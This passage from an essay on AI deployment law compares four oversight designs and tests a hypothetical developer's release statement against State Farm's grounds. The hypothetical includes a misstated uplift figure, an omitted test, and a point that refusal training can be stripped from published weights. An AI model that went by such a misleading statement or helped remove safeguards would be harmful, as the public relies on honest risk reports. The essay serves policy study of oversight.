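AI could also help people check reasons. Caputo expects courts, legislators and the public to use it to search large records and find the assumptions that matter. With AI, a small campaign group might need only a day to find a missing comparison in a file as long as the one on the asbestos ban, though a person would still have to confirm the finding.

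### Four possible designs

A law could require only that the developer publish its reasons. This is fast and cheap, and it lets critics point out when the developer's actions don't match those reasons. But the developer decides what to include, and nobody has to answer the critics or stop the release.

A regulator could instead decide whether to allow each release, and give reasons either way. Administrative law would then apply to the regulator, including the duty to address evidence and alternatives. The regulator could also demand internal documents. The main danger is that a poorly justified approval could go unchallenged, because the developer will not contest it and outsiders may lack standing.

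An expert appeal board could examine the regulator's technical reasons more closely than a court would. In the United States, such a board might now find it harder to stay independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president.

Finally, outsiders could have a right to petition the regulator and receive a reasoned answer by a deadline. They may notice what the developer and the regulator missed. Because AI makes it easy to send thousands of petitions, the law could require each one to identify a specific weakness, as EU courts do when campaigners challenge the approval of a genetically modified crop.

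### A deployment statement tested against State Farm

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model. It recruits 80 volunteers with no laboratory training and asks them to carry out a harmless procedure with 20 steps. Half use only the internet and complete an average of 8 steps. The other half also use the model and average 11. In a separate test, the model refuses 480 of 500 dangerous questions.

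The developer's safety framework requires extra protections if a model improves volunteers' results by at least 25 percent compared with using the internet alone. In its deployment statement, the developer reports both averages and claims that the improvement was only 15 percent. It also says that the yearly chance of the model causing a catastrophe is below one in ten million because the model refuses dangerous requests, and that waiting three months would cost $60 million in revenue. It does not mention another internal test, in which volunteers completed 15 steps using a version without the refusal training.

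Assume that a statute makes danger to the public the only test for release. Each of *State Farm*'s four grounds then exposes a flaw:

1. *Relying on a factor the legislature did not intend.* The lost revenue has nothing to do with danger to the public.
2. *Ignoring an important aspect of the problem.* Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the refusal training, but the statement does not consider this. It also ignores the obvious alternative of keeping the weights private and offering the model through the company's own servers.
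3. *Contradicting the evidence.* The developer divided the 3 extra steps by all 20 steps, which gives 15 percent. The framework compares the two groups, so the right figure is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent, well over the limit.
4. *Giving an implausible explanation.* Even if the model had refused all 500 questions, the developer could only be about 95 percent confident that it would answer fewer than 0.6 percent of similar ones. It actually answered 4 percent. Neither number comes close to supporting a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe.

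How early someone catches these flaws depends on the timetable. Suppose the statement appears on release day under the first design. Under the second, the regulator receives the full file 60 days before release and decides 30 days before. An appeal board, open to outsiders, rules on any challenge to that decision 10 days before release. Under the petition design, the developer publishes a draft 60 days before release, outsiders have 14 days to object, and the regulator must answer within the next 14 days, at least 32 days before release.

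| Flaw | Developer publishes | Regulator decides | Expert board | Outsiders petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Visible on release day, but no one can act on it | Caught 30 days before | Caught 10 days before, if someone appeals | Answer due 32 days before |
| Refusal training ignored | Experts may suspect it on release day | Caught 30 days before, if the regulator can demand all test results | Caught 10 days before, and the board could order a new test | Experts can ask for the missing test 46 days before |
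| Wrong percentage | Anyone can recalculate it on release day | Caught 30 days before | Caught 10 days before, if the regulator missed it | Answer due 32 days before |
| One-in-ten-million claim | Statisticians can dispute it on release day | Caught 30 days before, if the staff have the skills | The most likely reviewer to catch it, 10 days before | Answer due 32 days before |

Publication alone would let readers find at least three of the flaws, but only on the day the weights became public. The biosecurity researcher would be most useful under the petition design, because she would know to ask what happened without the refusal training. She would still need the regulator to obtain the hidden result and to have the power to delay the release. The draft would also have to include both groups' averages, because she could not discover from the 15 percent figure alone that the real improvement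 was 37.5 percent.

The regulator might approve the model anyway, perhaps by accepting the developer's percentage without checking it. The researcher would then need her own right to go to the board. A court could also find the mistake, but it would probably need more than 30 days, so it would have to suspend the release first.

The deadlines would matter less if the developer kept the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It could then withdraw the model as soon as a reviewer confirmed the error, but it could not take back any dangerous instructions the model had already given.
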